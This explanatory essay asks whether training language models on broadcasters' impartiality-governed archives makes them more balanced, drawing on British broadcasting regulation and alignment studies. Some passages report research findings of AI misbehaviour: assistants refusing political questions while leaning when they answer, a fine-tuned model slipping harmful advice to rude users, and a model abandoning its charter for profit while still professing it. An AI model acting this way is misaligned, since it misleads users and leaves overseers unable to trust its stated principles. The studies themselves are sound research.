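# Whether pretraining on broadcasters' archives makes language models more balanced

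## The question, and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. That collection includes news, some of it from broadcasters required by law or charter to be accurate and impartial. The BBC is the best known of them. In 2024, when the BBC was considering building its own language model, a member of the House of Lords and parts of the press suggested that an archive produced under such rules might help with bias in these models. The question is whether training on this kind of text makes a model treat contested topics more evenly than it otherwise would.

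Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Britain should cut immigration. The chatbot might reply that it should, cite the pressure on housing and public services, and leave out the arguments that employers, hospitals and universities have made against a cut. It might instead set out the main arguments for and against, give official figures where they exist, and separate the points that depend on evidence from those that depend on values. Or it might call immigration a sensitive subject and suggest that the user read a range of sources.

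Only the reply that sets out both sides shows a *balance norm*, a disposition to present the main views on a contested question fairly and to state settled facts as settled. The number of visas the government issued last year is a settled fact, so a reply that treated it as having two sides would show false balance, which gives a poorly supported view the same standing as a well supported one.

A *viewpoint lean* is the direction in which a model's answers tilt on political questions, which is separate from whether the model meets the balance norm. A model that argues for lower immigration in half of its replies and for higher immigration in the other half has no lean on average, but no user gets a fair account from it. A model can also describe both sides fairly nearly every time and still tilt one way when a user presses it to choose.

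Refusing to answer is different from both. It is easily mistaken for balance, but a model that often refuses may still lean when it does answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked several commercial assistants about abortion and found that all of them except GPT looked balanced if refusals counted as moderate answers. The systems that did take positions showed clear leans. DeepSeek answered few of the questions, and when it did, it gave liberal replies to everyone except strong conservatives, who got strongly anti-abortion ones.

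Some recent grading schemes score these things separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives separate scores to one-sided coverage, political opinions presented as the model's own, and refusals without a valid reason. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a judge model compares the replies to two opposite requests on the same topic, then rates each reply for refusal and hedging. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a five-point scale from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, with "balanced" in the middle. That scale measures lean, so a model could average three on it if some of its replies were one-sided to the left and others to the right.

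### The stages of training

A language model starts as a network of numbers, called parameters, with random values. It processes text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5.

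This objective rewards accurate prediction, not truth or fairness, so the model learns whatever patterns help it predict, including grammar, facts about the world and the conventions of a genre. For example, if news reports usually follow a minister's claim with the opposition's response, a model that has learned this pattern will predict the next sentence better than one that has not. An archive could make a model more balanced only through patterns like this.

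Pretraining is the first and longest stage of this process, and it produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about immigration, it may produce an answer, a list of similar questions, or the opening of a newspaper column, depending on what tended to follow such words in its training text.

Most leading developers do not publish the sizes of their training stages, but a few open projects do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of next-word training followed. One used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. The other used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, so that it could handle longer texts. For the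 larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine more days, including repeated runs with different settings.

Post-training is the set of later stages that turn the text predictor into an assistant. Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, gives an unusually full picture of it. According to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, the model with eight billion parameters went through the following steps:

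- Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens of text, which produced the earlier version, Apertus 1.0.
- Continued pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. Continued pretraining means further next-word training of an existing model on a chosen set of documents.
- Training on example answers, about 159 billion tokens in all. Only 7.8% of those tokens were text, or roughly 12 billion.
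- Reinforcement learning on a pool of 349,300 prompts, in which the model earned a reward when a program could confirm its answer, for instance by running the code it had written.
- Preference learning on 242,688 prompts. The model wrote twelve answers to each, a second model scored them, and training raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst.
- A short final stage on 8,354 prompts. A judge model read each answer next to the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles, and wrote comments on how the answer could follow the charter more closely. Training then moved the model towards the answer that those comments favoured.

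This list omits a shorter round of training on long documents, which came before the reinforcement learning. Very little of the example material concerned politics. Multilingual conversation, mathematics and code made up about 70% of the examples in the text portion, and a set called "Swiss Charter Q&A" contributed 88 examples out of 3.7 million.

The example answers come to less than 1% of the tokens in the two stages before them, and the charter stage is tiny compared with the rest. But a stage's size is a poor guide to its influence, because the later stages directly shape how the assistant replies to a user, while most pretraining text is not a reply to a user.

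The stages are also less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage, before post-training began. A developer who bought a broadcaster's archive could therefore use it at several points. It could go into the trillions of tokens at the start, where it would be a small part of the mixture, or into a later, smaller stage, where it would make up a far larger share. The developer could also use it as raw material for example answers. A result for one of these uses need not hold for the others.

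### What counts as a governed archive

A *governed archive* is text or speech transcripts that a broadcaster produced under a written and enforced code of accuracy and impartiality. The British standard is *due impartiality*. Impartiality means favouring no side, and "due" means to a degree adequate to the subject and the type of programme.

Because of that qualification, only part of a broadcaster's output counts as a governed archive. The rules fully cover news and current affairs, but they do not apply in the same way to drama, comedy and sport. A play can have a hero with strong political views and give the hero's opponents no good lines. A satirical show can mock one party for half an hour, and a football commentator can plainly want the home side to win. Other standards apply to such programmes, but nobody expects each of them to set out both sides of a public controversy, so there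 is no particular reason to expect a model trained on their scripts to learn to do so.

How much of an archive this leaves out depends on the archive. Fry (2026) reports in *Archive meets the algorithm* that the BBC's footage library draws on more than one million hours of material. Natural history and true crime are popular with the producers who license its clips, who also enquire about entertainment, science, travel, celebrity and music. Because these buyers make programmes and videos, their requests are a poor guide to what an AI developer would want, but they give an idea of how much of the library is not news. Footage also has to be converted to text before a text model can learn from it. The BBC's online text archive is separate and probably contains a larger share of journalism.

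### Where the proposal came from

On 5 March 2024 three BBC executives gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, and the transcript appears in the committee's *The future of news* (2024). Lord Knight of Weymouth asked Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC's director of nations, how the BBC was managing bias in the data behind generative AI. Talfan Davies answered that the BBC would publish nothing without active human oversight and would be very cautious with existing models until it had complete confidence in their output. Lord Knight then asked whether the BBC wanted to build its own model from its "glorious impartial news content". Talfan Davies said that the BBC was looking at this, alone or with a partner, and would need to assess the cost. He said it held almost 80 years of audio and video and a huge online text archive.

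On 21 March, the Financial Times reported two separate BBC plans, which Robson (2024) summarises in *BBC in talks to sell archive to tech companies*. The BBC was considering a model for internal use, which would help journalists write and source stories. It was also talking to technology companies, including Amazon, about selling access to its archive as training data. The BBC confirmed only part of this. It told Reuters that it was looking at a language model trained on text, with output for the BBC's use alone, as James reported in *Britain's BBC considers building in-house AI model*. It also said that it had no agreement with any organisation for the training of commercial models. In the same statement, it listed "potential bias within such models" among the issues it was examining.

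The argument about balance appeared in press coverage of these plans. The Asia Business Daily's *BBC Plans AI Development... Discussing Content Deal with Amazon* cited an assessment from foreign media that the BBC's data could be useful for training unbiased models because the BBC advocates political neutrality. That is a reason a buyer might value the archive, but it is not a finding about any model. The assessment also includes no explanation of how the BBC's commitment to neutrality would make a model trained on its text unbiased.

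The BBC's later public statements had more to do with style. In April 2024 its head of AI research, Danijela Horak, spoke of adapting an open-source model with the BBC's own data to make it fluent in the corporation's workflows, tone and style (Flatt, *Move over, Black Mirror*, 2024). A year later Peter Archer, who led the BBC's work on generative AI, described a BBC language model that "reflects the BBC style and standards" (Borchardt, *Q&A with Peter Archer*, 2025). Archer called the approach constitutional AI. The term usually refers to a method in which written principles guide a model's later training, and if Archer meant it in that sense, the BBC was not relying on the archive alone to convey its standards. By June 2025 a BBC-trained model was about to enter a public trial, in which it would put reports from the Local Democracy Reporting Service into house style (NewscastStudio, *BBC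 begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools*, 2025). House style governs spelling, structure and phrasing, so a model could master it and still be as one-sided on immigration as before.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models with and without a public broadcaster's archive and then measured how evenly they treat contested questions. The closest studies address this indirectly. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) further pretrained two early models on partisan news and social media, and found that left-leaning text generally moved them left and right-leaning text moved them right. It measured political lean rather than even treatment, and used deliberately partisan text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a strong correlation between the political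 content of training data and the stances of the resulting models, but left the effect of changing the data to future work.

Without a direct test, three positions remain open. The first is that the archive teaches balance, because a model that learns to predict balanced reporting also learns to treat each side fairly. The second is that post-training determines how balanced an assistant is, because example answers, preference judgements and written principles shape its replies to political questions far more than any one source of pretraining text. The third is that a model picks up the broadcaster's own viewpoint from the archive, including its choice of topics, its vocabulary and its sense of which opinions are respectable. These positions are partly compatible. For example, a model could learn from the same archive to present two sides of the immigration debate and to leave out a third.

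## What broadcasters' impartiality rules require

The Communications Act 2003 sets out British broadcasters' legal duty to be impartial, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, turns it into the numbered rules of its Broadcasting Code. The BBC must follow that Code in its programmes, and its Royal Charter, its Agreement with the government and its own Editorial Guidelines also require impartiality. The requirements differ across the BBC's output, and its web articles, which make up most of its text archive, came under an enforceable outside code only in November 2026.

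### The duties in the Act and the Code

Under the Act, all broadcast news must be duly accurate and duly impartial, as Baxter (2023), then Ofcom's director of standards, explained in conference slides. For other programmes, *Communications Act 2003, Section 320* (2003) requires television and national radio services to preserve due impartiality on "matters of political or industrial controversy" and "matters relating to current ...". It also bars the company that provides a service from airing its own opinions on these matters, except on broadcasting itself. Local radio has the lighter duty of not giving undue prominence to particular views across its whole output.

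The terms "controversy" and "current public policy" are both broad. According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2024), a controversy is an issue that politicians, industry or the media are debating. Current public policy includes policies that a government has already decided, even if nobody disputes them, so the rules cover a tax that every large party supports.

The word "due" means that the duty varies with the subject, the type of programme, the channel, the likely expectations of the audience and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. Broadcasters need not give each view equal time, include every argument or put an alternative viewpoint in every news story. Ofcom accepts that a programme can sometimes leave out an opposing view that is inconsistent with established fact. But if a news item criticises an organisation, the broadcaster should consider whether to include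 the organisation's response.

A stricter duty applies to *major* matters, which are generally those of national or international importance. Rule 5.12 of the Code requires broadcasters to include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give each due weight. They may challenge those views, but they may not include them only to dismiss them and promote their own.

News presenters and reporters may not give their own opinions on controversial matters. Presenters of phone-ins, discussions and clearly labelled "personal view" programmes may do so if alternative viewpoints are adequately represented in the programme or across a series. The transcript of a lawful current affairs programme can therefore contain an hour of a presenter arguing for lower immigration with callers who disagree. An archive governed by these rules would include both this transcript and news bulletins, though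 they are very different examples of balance.

### Over what unit balance is judged

For most controversial subjects, the Act allows a broadcaster to achieve balance over "a series of programmes taken as a whole". The government's explanatory note, *Section 320* (2003), describes a looser test, balance over all the programmes on a service. Ofcom defines a series more narrowly. The programmes must be on the same service, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and have an editorial link and a similar audience. The broadcaster should normally tell the audience about the link. Ofcom says that balancing an 8 p.m. programme only with one at 3 a.m. is most unlikely to be acceptable. On major matters, balance must appear in each programme or in "clearly linked and timely programmes".

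The balancing material has to come from the same broadcaster. RT, a Russian state-funded channel, argued in court that its viewers already knew the British government's position from other media. The court rejected this argument because the Act places the duty on the provider of the service, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. An appeal court later agreed that a dominant narrative in other media did not override the duty, according to another law firm, Wiggin.

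Ofcom considers the context of each programme, so it can treat the same material differently in different programmes. In November 2025 the channel GB News showed an interview with Donald Trump at midnight and repeated it twelve hours later. Trump called climate change a hoax in the interview, and the presenter did not challenge the claim, according to Prolific North's *GB News at it again as Ofcom opens investigation*. Ofcom decided not to pursue the midnight broadcast but opened an investigation into the repeat, according to Echo Live's *Ofcom to investigate GB News over Donald Trump interview*.

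Individual reports in a broadcaster's archive can be one-sided even if the broadcaster followed impartiality rules. Suppose it runs one report on the case for a new runway on Monday and another on the case against it on Tuesday, and tells viewers that the two belong together. The reports can comply as a pair. If a developer's dataset contains only Monday's report, or stores the two as unrelated documents, it lacks the balance that made them acceptable.

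### Which rules cover BBC web articles

Ofcom, an outside regulator, has enforced impartiality in the BBC's television, radio and on-demand programmes since 2017. Before that, the BBC's own governing body judged complaints about impartiality. Ofcom's enforcement covers less than a decade of the almost 80 years of audio and video that the BBC told the Lords committee about.

It covers far less of the web text. Until November 2026, someone who objected to a BBC article had to complain to the BBC first and could then ask Ofcom for an opinion on whether the article met the BBC's own Guidelines. Ofcom's *BBC Online Material* (2017) states that the regulator had no enforcement powers over this material. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) explains that the opinion was not binding but could include a recommendation.

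In December 2025 the government and the BBC changed their Agreement. Under the UK Government's *Updates to BBC Framework Agreement* (2025), Ofcom had to write a code for BBC online material, including written text, and the BBC must follow it in everything it posts from the day the code is published. Ofcom published the code on 19 November 2026, according to its *Statement* (2026). RadioToday's *Ofcom warns BBC over trust and major savings* (2026) describes the new standards as enforceable.

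Ofcom's consultation draft of the *BBC Online Material Code* (2026) applies most of the broadcasting rules to the web. It replaces "programme" with "online item", which can be a text article with its links, pictures and video. The BBC may balance a subject within one item or over a series of linked items, in which case it should normally make the link clear to readers. The draft gives the example of a set of news articles that each focus on one viewpoint.

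The new code does not apply to articles posted before the changeover. Those stay under the old arrangement and its time limits for complaints, so almost nobody can now bring a complaint about an article from 2010. The code also does not cover BBC World Service content. The BBC's news website dates from 1997, and by early December 2026 the code had been in force for just over two weeks.

The BBC therefore wrote nearly all of its web archive under its own Guidelines, and mainly policed it itself. The archive is still governed, but enforcement is weaker than that word might suggest. The Guidelines do, however, apply to everything the BBC produces. *Section 1*, their opening chapter, refers to the Charter, which gives the BBC a mission to provide impartial and high-quality output for all audiences. *Section 2* commits the BBC to due impartiality in all its output and defines the term much as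 Ofcom does. In some areas the Guidelines go further than the Broadcasting Code.

Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that the current edition took effect in September 2025 and replaced one from 2019. Most of the archive therefore predates it too. The principle seems to have changed less than the regulator, though. A superseded edition, the BBC's *Section 04 Impartiality*, already told staff to aim for "due weight" instead of equal proportions on a web page, and warned that omitting an important perspective could damage the BBC's reputation for impartiality.

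### Australia, the United States and British newspapers

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation Act 1983 requires the board of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) to ensure that news and information are accurate and impartial "according to the recognized standards of objective journalism". The ABC's editorial policies describe the marks of impartiality, which include "a balance that follows the weight of evidence" and opportunities over time for the principal perspectives on contested matters to be expressed. As in Britain, a single item need not contain every view.

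From 1949, the American fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. A one-sided programme was acceptable if the station aired other views elsewhere in its schedule. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, so an American station's transcripts from 2005 are not evidence of the doctrine's effects.

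British newspapers have no duty of balance. Most large titles belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which applies the Editors' Code of Practice. The code's accuracy clause says newspapers must take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, and must distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. A newspaper can comply with the code while campaigning, choosing which true facts to report and supporting one party for decades.

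Newspapers and broadcasters both have editors, lawyers and accuracy rules, but only broadcasters must be impartial. If a model became more balanced after training on BBC text, comparing it with a model trained on newspaper text would help show whether the impartiality rules were responsible or whether any professionally edited news would have had the same effect.

### One report under each code

Suppose MPs vote 310 to 270 to ban new gas boilers from 2035. A reporter writes that burning gas warms the climate, quotes a minister saying the ban will save the average household £200 a year, and describes the argument over whether the ban is worth its cost.

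| Code | The science of warming | The merits of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's rules for broadcasters | Report it accurately. No sceptic is needed, because Ofcom regards the basic science as settled. | Include an appropriately wide range of significant views, in this report or in clearly linked ones. |
| ABC policies | Follow the weight of evidence, which gives sceptics no equal standing. | Give the principal perspectives a hearing over time. |
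| US fairness doctrine, until 1987 | No separate test of evidence. The station would first have judged whether the science was itself a controversial issue. | Give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity somewhere in the station's output. |
| Editors' Code for newspapers | Take care not to mislead or distort. | No balance needed. The paper may campaign for or against the ban if it separates comment from fact. |

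The minister's £200 figure is a factual claim, but it is also a forecast that depends on future energy prices, so it doesn't fit neatly in either column. Ofcom advises broadcasters to put statistics in context and to take care before making unequivocal statements about contentious findings. A careful report would attribute the figure to the minister and mention a credible estimate that differs. Someone judging a model's balance would have to check its replies for both, because a reply that repeated the £200 as fact would favour the government without stating any opinion.

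The British and Australian codes lead to the same answer on the science of warming, but their tests differ and could later lead to different answers. Ofcom suggests that broadcasters deciding whether a matter is settled consider whether science has established it and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions still challenge it. If a large party began to reject the science, a British broadcaster might have to reconsider how it treats the subject, even though the evidence had not changed. The ABC's test refers only to the evidence. It is clearer on the science but helps little with the merits of the ban, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about who should pay.

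Ofcom applied the distinction between science and policy to *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a 2007 Channel 4 documentary that disputed human-caused warming. It found that the part about policy towards developing countries broke the rules on major matters. It found no breach of those rules in the parts about the science, because it considered the science settled and so no longer a political controversy. Treating a question as settled frees broadcasters from having to include sceptics, but it also takes the question out of the special impartiality rules. The duty of due accuracy covers only news, and other factual programmes have a looser duty not to materially mislead. A documentary in a governed archive may therefore be less reliable on settled science than a news report.

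### Complaints, rulings and penalties

Viewers can complain about a commercial channel directly to Ofcom, while complaints about the BBC normally go to the BBC first. Ofcom then decides whether to investigate. If it finds a breach, it publishes its decision and reasons, and can impose a penalty when the breach is serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless.

Enforcing these rules can take months. On 12 February 2024 GB News broadcast *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, a live, hour-long programme in which Rishi Sunak answered questions from a studio audience. Ofcom received more than 500 complaints (Stanley, 2026, *A fine old mess*). GB News said it had been in talks with the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, about a similar programme, but none was confirmed. On 20 May 2024 Ofcom found that the channel had breached rules 5.11 and 5.12, which cover major matters. In October it announced a £100,000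 fine, saying that Sunak had "a mostly uncontested platform" before a general election and that GB News had not provided balance in a clearly linked and timely programme.

GB News challenged the fine in the High Court and lost. Mrs Justice Collins Rice gave judgment on 4 December 2026, almost three years after the broadcast (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *GB News -v- OFCOM*, 2026). RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reported that the channel was considering an appeal. Some critics think Ofcom acts too rarely. Barnett, for example, argues in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (2026) that the regulator misunderstands the law it enforces.

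### What the process leaves in the text

Some of this work is visible in a finished article or transcript. A reader can see opposing quotations, the source given for a disputed figure, and questions in which a presenter puts the other side to a guest. Broadcasters may also report that an organisation refused to comment, which Ofcom lists among the ways to maintain impartiality. Labels can mark an item as a personal view or as part of a series. Corrections can appear too, because broadcasters should normally acknowledge and correct significant mistakes in news quickly.

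Other traces exist, but in separate documents. Ofcom's ruling against the Sunak programme would not change a transcript of it, so a developer who trained a model on the transcript would have to attach the ruling to mark the programme as a failure. Such rulings explain in detail what was wrong, but they cover few programmes. Most complaints leave a much shorter record. In a 2026 bulletin on BBC web articles, Ofcom listed a piece on "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of a more attractive face, with little more than its headline, a date, the category "impartiality" and the number of complaints.

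Broadcasters' archives record almost none of the decisions that editors make before publication. An editor may reject a draft because it relies on one campaign group, ask for a second economist's view, or cut a loaded adjective. The archive contains the published version, but not the rejected draft or the editor's reasons. It also has no record of the stories that the newsroom considered and decided not to run.

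## The case that rule-governed archives teach balance

People who expect an archive to teach balance think a model doesn't need the rejected drafts or the editors' reasons, because a very large number of finished reports show what the rules produce. Staff of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) make this case most fully in *ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which describes ABC news articles as a real-world example of "human annotated data". AI companies usually get such data by paying people to label or compare a model's answers. The ABC's journalists have in effect done this work already, since every article had to meet the editorial standards in force when it appeared. Seneque and colleagues think the journalists' work goes well beyond what crowd workers provide, and they call high-quality data the key competitive advantage of public broadcasters.

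They also argue that accountability is a reason for a broadcaster to align its model with its own articles, even if doing so makes no difference to the answers. If a user asked why the model gave a biased answer, the broadcaster would struggle to justify having aligned it with Reddit threads.

An archive can make an assistant more balanced only if three things are true. First, the editorial code must leave regular patterns in the text, such as attributed claims, opposing views placed together, and cautious verbs ("said" where a partisan writer might use "admitted"). Second, the base model must learn those patterns through next-word training. Third, the assistant that a developer builds from that model must keep them when it answers users.

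### The patterns a code leaves

Many of the features that an impartiality code produces in news reports are also common in professional news generally. A newspaper campaigning against a boiler ban will still attribute its quotations and ask the minister for a comment. A broadcaster's report should differ in how much space it gives the other side, how strongly it presents that side's case, and whether the reporter gives a verdict, but these patterns are harder to detect than quotation marks.

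The model also has to learn when to apply the pattern, because following every claim with its opposite would produce false balance. An archive includes replies to disputed claims but not to settled facts, so a model could in principle learn which claims need a reply. But it would learn this from editors' judgments at the time, and a 1995 report may present a question as open even though later research settled it.

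### A worked example

Suppose a model has to predict whether an opposing view will appear in the two paragraphs after a political party's claim. Suppose also that one does 70% of the time in a broadcaster's archive, but 20% of the time in a collection of other web pages, including campaign sites, blogs and comment threads.

A model trained only on the web pages will give an opposing view a probability of about 0.2, but 70% of the broadcaster's reports include one. The model's average loss on those reports, taking the loss as −log *p* for whichever outcome occurred, is 0.7 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 0.22, or about 1.19. With a probability of 0.7, the loss would be only 0.61. Training reduces the loss, so continued pretraining on the archive would move the model towards 0.7. A real model makes this prediction one token at a time, through words such as "but" or the name of the opposition party, but training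 would have the same effect.

A developer would normally mix the archive with other text. If the archive supplies one in ten of these passages, an opposing view follows 25% of claims overall. The model could give an opposing view a probability of 0.25 after every claim, or it could use clues in the text to tell the two sources apart.

| Probability the model gives to an opposing view | Loss on the broadcaster's reports | Loss on other pages | Average loss |
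|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 everywhere | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 for the broadcaster, 0.2 elsewhere | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A model that separates the sources has a lower loss than one that doesn't. Next-word training therefore rewards a model for learning the archive's pattern, but also for confining that pattern to text that looks like the archive.

The probability that a model's answer includes an opposing view depends on what kind of text the user's question resembles. If that probability is 0.7 for broadcaster-style text and 0.2 for other text, and the model gives broadcaster-style text a 10% weight, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25. With a 50% weight, it is 0.45, even though the model has learned the same thing about news reports.

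Wikipedia allows a rough check on real text, because volunteers write it under a neutrality policy and developers routinely include it in pretraining data. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested how well language models could apply that policy. When classifying edits, half of them biased and half acceptable, the models were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better at rewriting, removing 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, though they also made many changes that the editors had not. Crowd workers rated the models' versions as more neutral 70% of the time. The models could write neutral-sounding prose, but they did not judge neutrality the way Wikipedia's editors do. The study had no comparison model that had never seen Wikipedia, so it can't show how much of either result came from Wikipedia's text.

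### Whether the pattern stays with news reports

The main objection, which follows from the table, is that a model might write a balanced article when a user asks for one in the style of the BBC, but give a one-sided answer when the user simply asks whether Britain should cut immigration.

Research on source labels suggests that the worry is realistic. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. Afterwards, adding "wikipedia.org" to a prompt made toxic output several times less likely than using no address. The model had learned Wikipedia's style but used it more reliably with the label. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

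Ordinary pretraining text often has no source labels, but a news report's headline, dateline and house style can serve much the same purpose. A user's question usually has none of these. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied source labels using artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers controlled, and found that the labels' benefit depended on how the information in the prompt related to that structure.

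Defenders of the archive can answer that habits sometimes carry over from one format to another. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character was insulted and began to slip harmful advice into friendly replies. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on subjects the stories had not covered. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model fine-tuned only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

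When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. If news text works in the same way, the genre of a programme matters. A correspondent who patiently answers listeners' questions about a tax is doing something much closer to an assistant's job than two politicians interrupting each other in a studio are. The phone-ins and explainers in an archive might then teach an assistant more than the news bulletins do.

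An important limit of this evidence is that it comes from something much closer to post-training than to pretraining on an archive. GPT-4.1 was already an assistant, and the training presented each story as its reply to a user who had asked for one.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining, the stage that matters here. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in difficult situations. These documents, which included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. The model trained without the documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On questions for which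 the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents in ordinary formats can therefore change what a model does when someone addresses it as an assistant. But these documents were about AI systems, so they were obviously relevant to a model told that it was one. A news report on a boiler ban includes a minister, an opposition spokesman and a reporter, and nothing in it indicates that an AI assistant should behave like the reporter.

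A developer could supply that connection later. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments based on a written set of values into about 10% of their pretraining documents. They put a marker before each comment and used the same marker in the later training on conversations, so the model could link the commenter with the assistant. Models trained on the comments from the start followed the values better than models trained on them only at the end of pretraining. The gains shrank when the example answers in post-training did not match the commenter's character. For a broadcaster's archive, the equivalent would be post-training the assistant to answer questions like a fair-minded correspondent.

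The link may also be easy to break. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules. They then showed it 8,192 example decisions in which obeying the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples favoured money over the charter, the figure fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter about as often when asked. An assistant could likewise explain due impartiality very well without practising it.

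Another of their results gives more support to using archives. The model applied rules less often when the documents described them without showing anyone following them. An archive consists almost entirely of demonstrations, so on this point it has an advantage over a dataset of written principles. However, the demonstrations in the experiment showed AI models following the charter, rather than journalists at work as in an archive.

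### Balance spread over several reports

A second objection is that when a broadcaster balances a subject over a series, with one report for a new runway and another against it, the model may never connect the two. Training programs usually shuffle documents, so the model may process the reports far apart.

A model could learn from many such pairs to argue either case equally readily. That would remove its lean toward one viewpoint, but it would not make any single answer balanced.

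Much of the balance in a broadcaster's archive sits inside single items, such as a studio debate with both sides in one transcript. Where the balance is spread across linked items, a developer can join them into one training document. Suppose that 70% of party claims in an archive appear with an opposing view in the same item, and another 20% have one in a linked item. A model trained on separate items would learn that 70% of claims come with an opposing view, while a model trained on joined items could learn that 90% do.

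Joining related items only works if the archive records which ones belong together. Even then, the opposing view may come 2,000 words after the claim. An assistant's answer is often a few hundred words long, so a model that had learned to present the other side that late might finish its answer before reaching it.

### The ABC's experiment

Seneque and colleagues considered pretraining a model on the ABC's own content and expected it to be capable. They decided against it because it was expensive and risked tying them to one model in a fast-moving field. Bloomberg, the financial news company, had pretrained a model partly on its own data, and GPT-4 had since overtaken that model. The ABC team chose a cheaper method that would work with any model.

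They began with news articles. For each one, they asked GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, to find a reasoning problem in the article, write a complex question about it, and answer the question step by step. Neither the question nor the answer could refer to the article. This produced 897 examples.

They then made a second dataset for preference learning, which needs a better and a worse answer to the same question. An archive holds only what editors approved, so GPT-4-turbo had to supply the worse answers. It rewrote each answer twice, once to fit the ABC's AI Principles and once to go against them, using as a guide two human-reviewed question-and-answer pairs from a search tool the ABC had built for its staff.

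The team trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the results with those from training on three public datasets, using 897 examples from each. OpenORCA and LIMA consist of example answers, and UltraFeedback of preferences. One benchmark was BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about groups such as the old or people of a certain nationality. Another was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions to which many people believe false answers. The table gives the percentage change from each model's score before this training.

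| Training data | BBQ, Mistral | BBQ, Llama | TruthfulQA, Mistral | TruthfulQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC example answers | +14.6 | +7.2 | +22.6 | +18.3 |
| OpenORCA | +12.8 | +16.3 | +11.0 | +22.6 |
| LIMA | −2.2 | −1.8 | +13.7 | +4.6 |
| ABC preferences | +5.3 | +7.5 | +18.0 | +23.5 |
| UltraFeedback | +5.3 | +7.6 | +12.3 | +21.8 |

The ABC data did well for its size but did not beat every other dataset on every test. Among the datasets of example answers, it came first on Mistral, but OpenORCA beat it on both benchmarks on Llama. Among the preference datasets, it led on TruthfulQA but did no better than UltraFeedback on BBQ. On a third benchmark, made up of science questions, the ABC data beat every control on both models. Meta trained its own assistant version of Llama on more than ten million human-annotated examples. The ABC's preference-trained model scored 5.2% higher than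 that version on TruthfulQA but much lower on BBQ.

The team also gave GPT-4-turbo the AI Principles as instructions, without training it. Its BBQ score was 77.5% higher than with a standard instruction to be helpful. Its TruthfulQA scores did not improve, and with some of the ABC's prompts they fell by up to 5.6%.

### Why the experiment leaves the question open

These results come from fine-tuning that used hardly any of the ABC's own prose. GPT-4-turbo wrote the training examples, under instructions to look for logical problems and not to mention the article. Seneque and colleagues measured how much information the examples shared with the articles and found little, as they had intended. They state that the examples were meant to improve the model's abilities, not to meet editorial standards. The models therefore had little opportunity to learn how an ABC reporter handles a dispute.

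The ABC's AI Principles were also the wrong ones for this purpose. They cover matters such as accuracy, openness, data protection and creators' rights, and the one on bias is about discrimination and inequality. None of them requires impartiality between political views or a range of perspectives. Those requirements are in the ABC's separate editorial policies.

The controls, OpenORCA and LIMA, also do not isolate the effect of the articles, because they differ from the ABC set in subject, style and method. A fairer comparison would have put newspaper articles through the same process with the same prompts.

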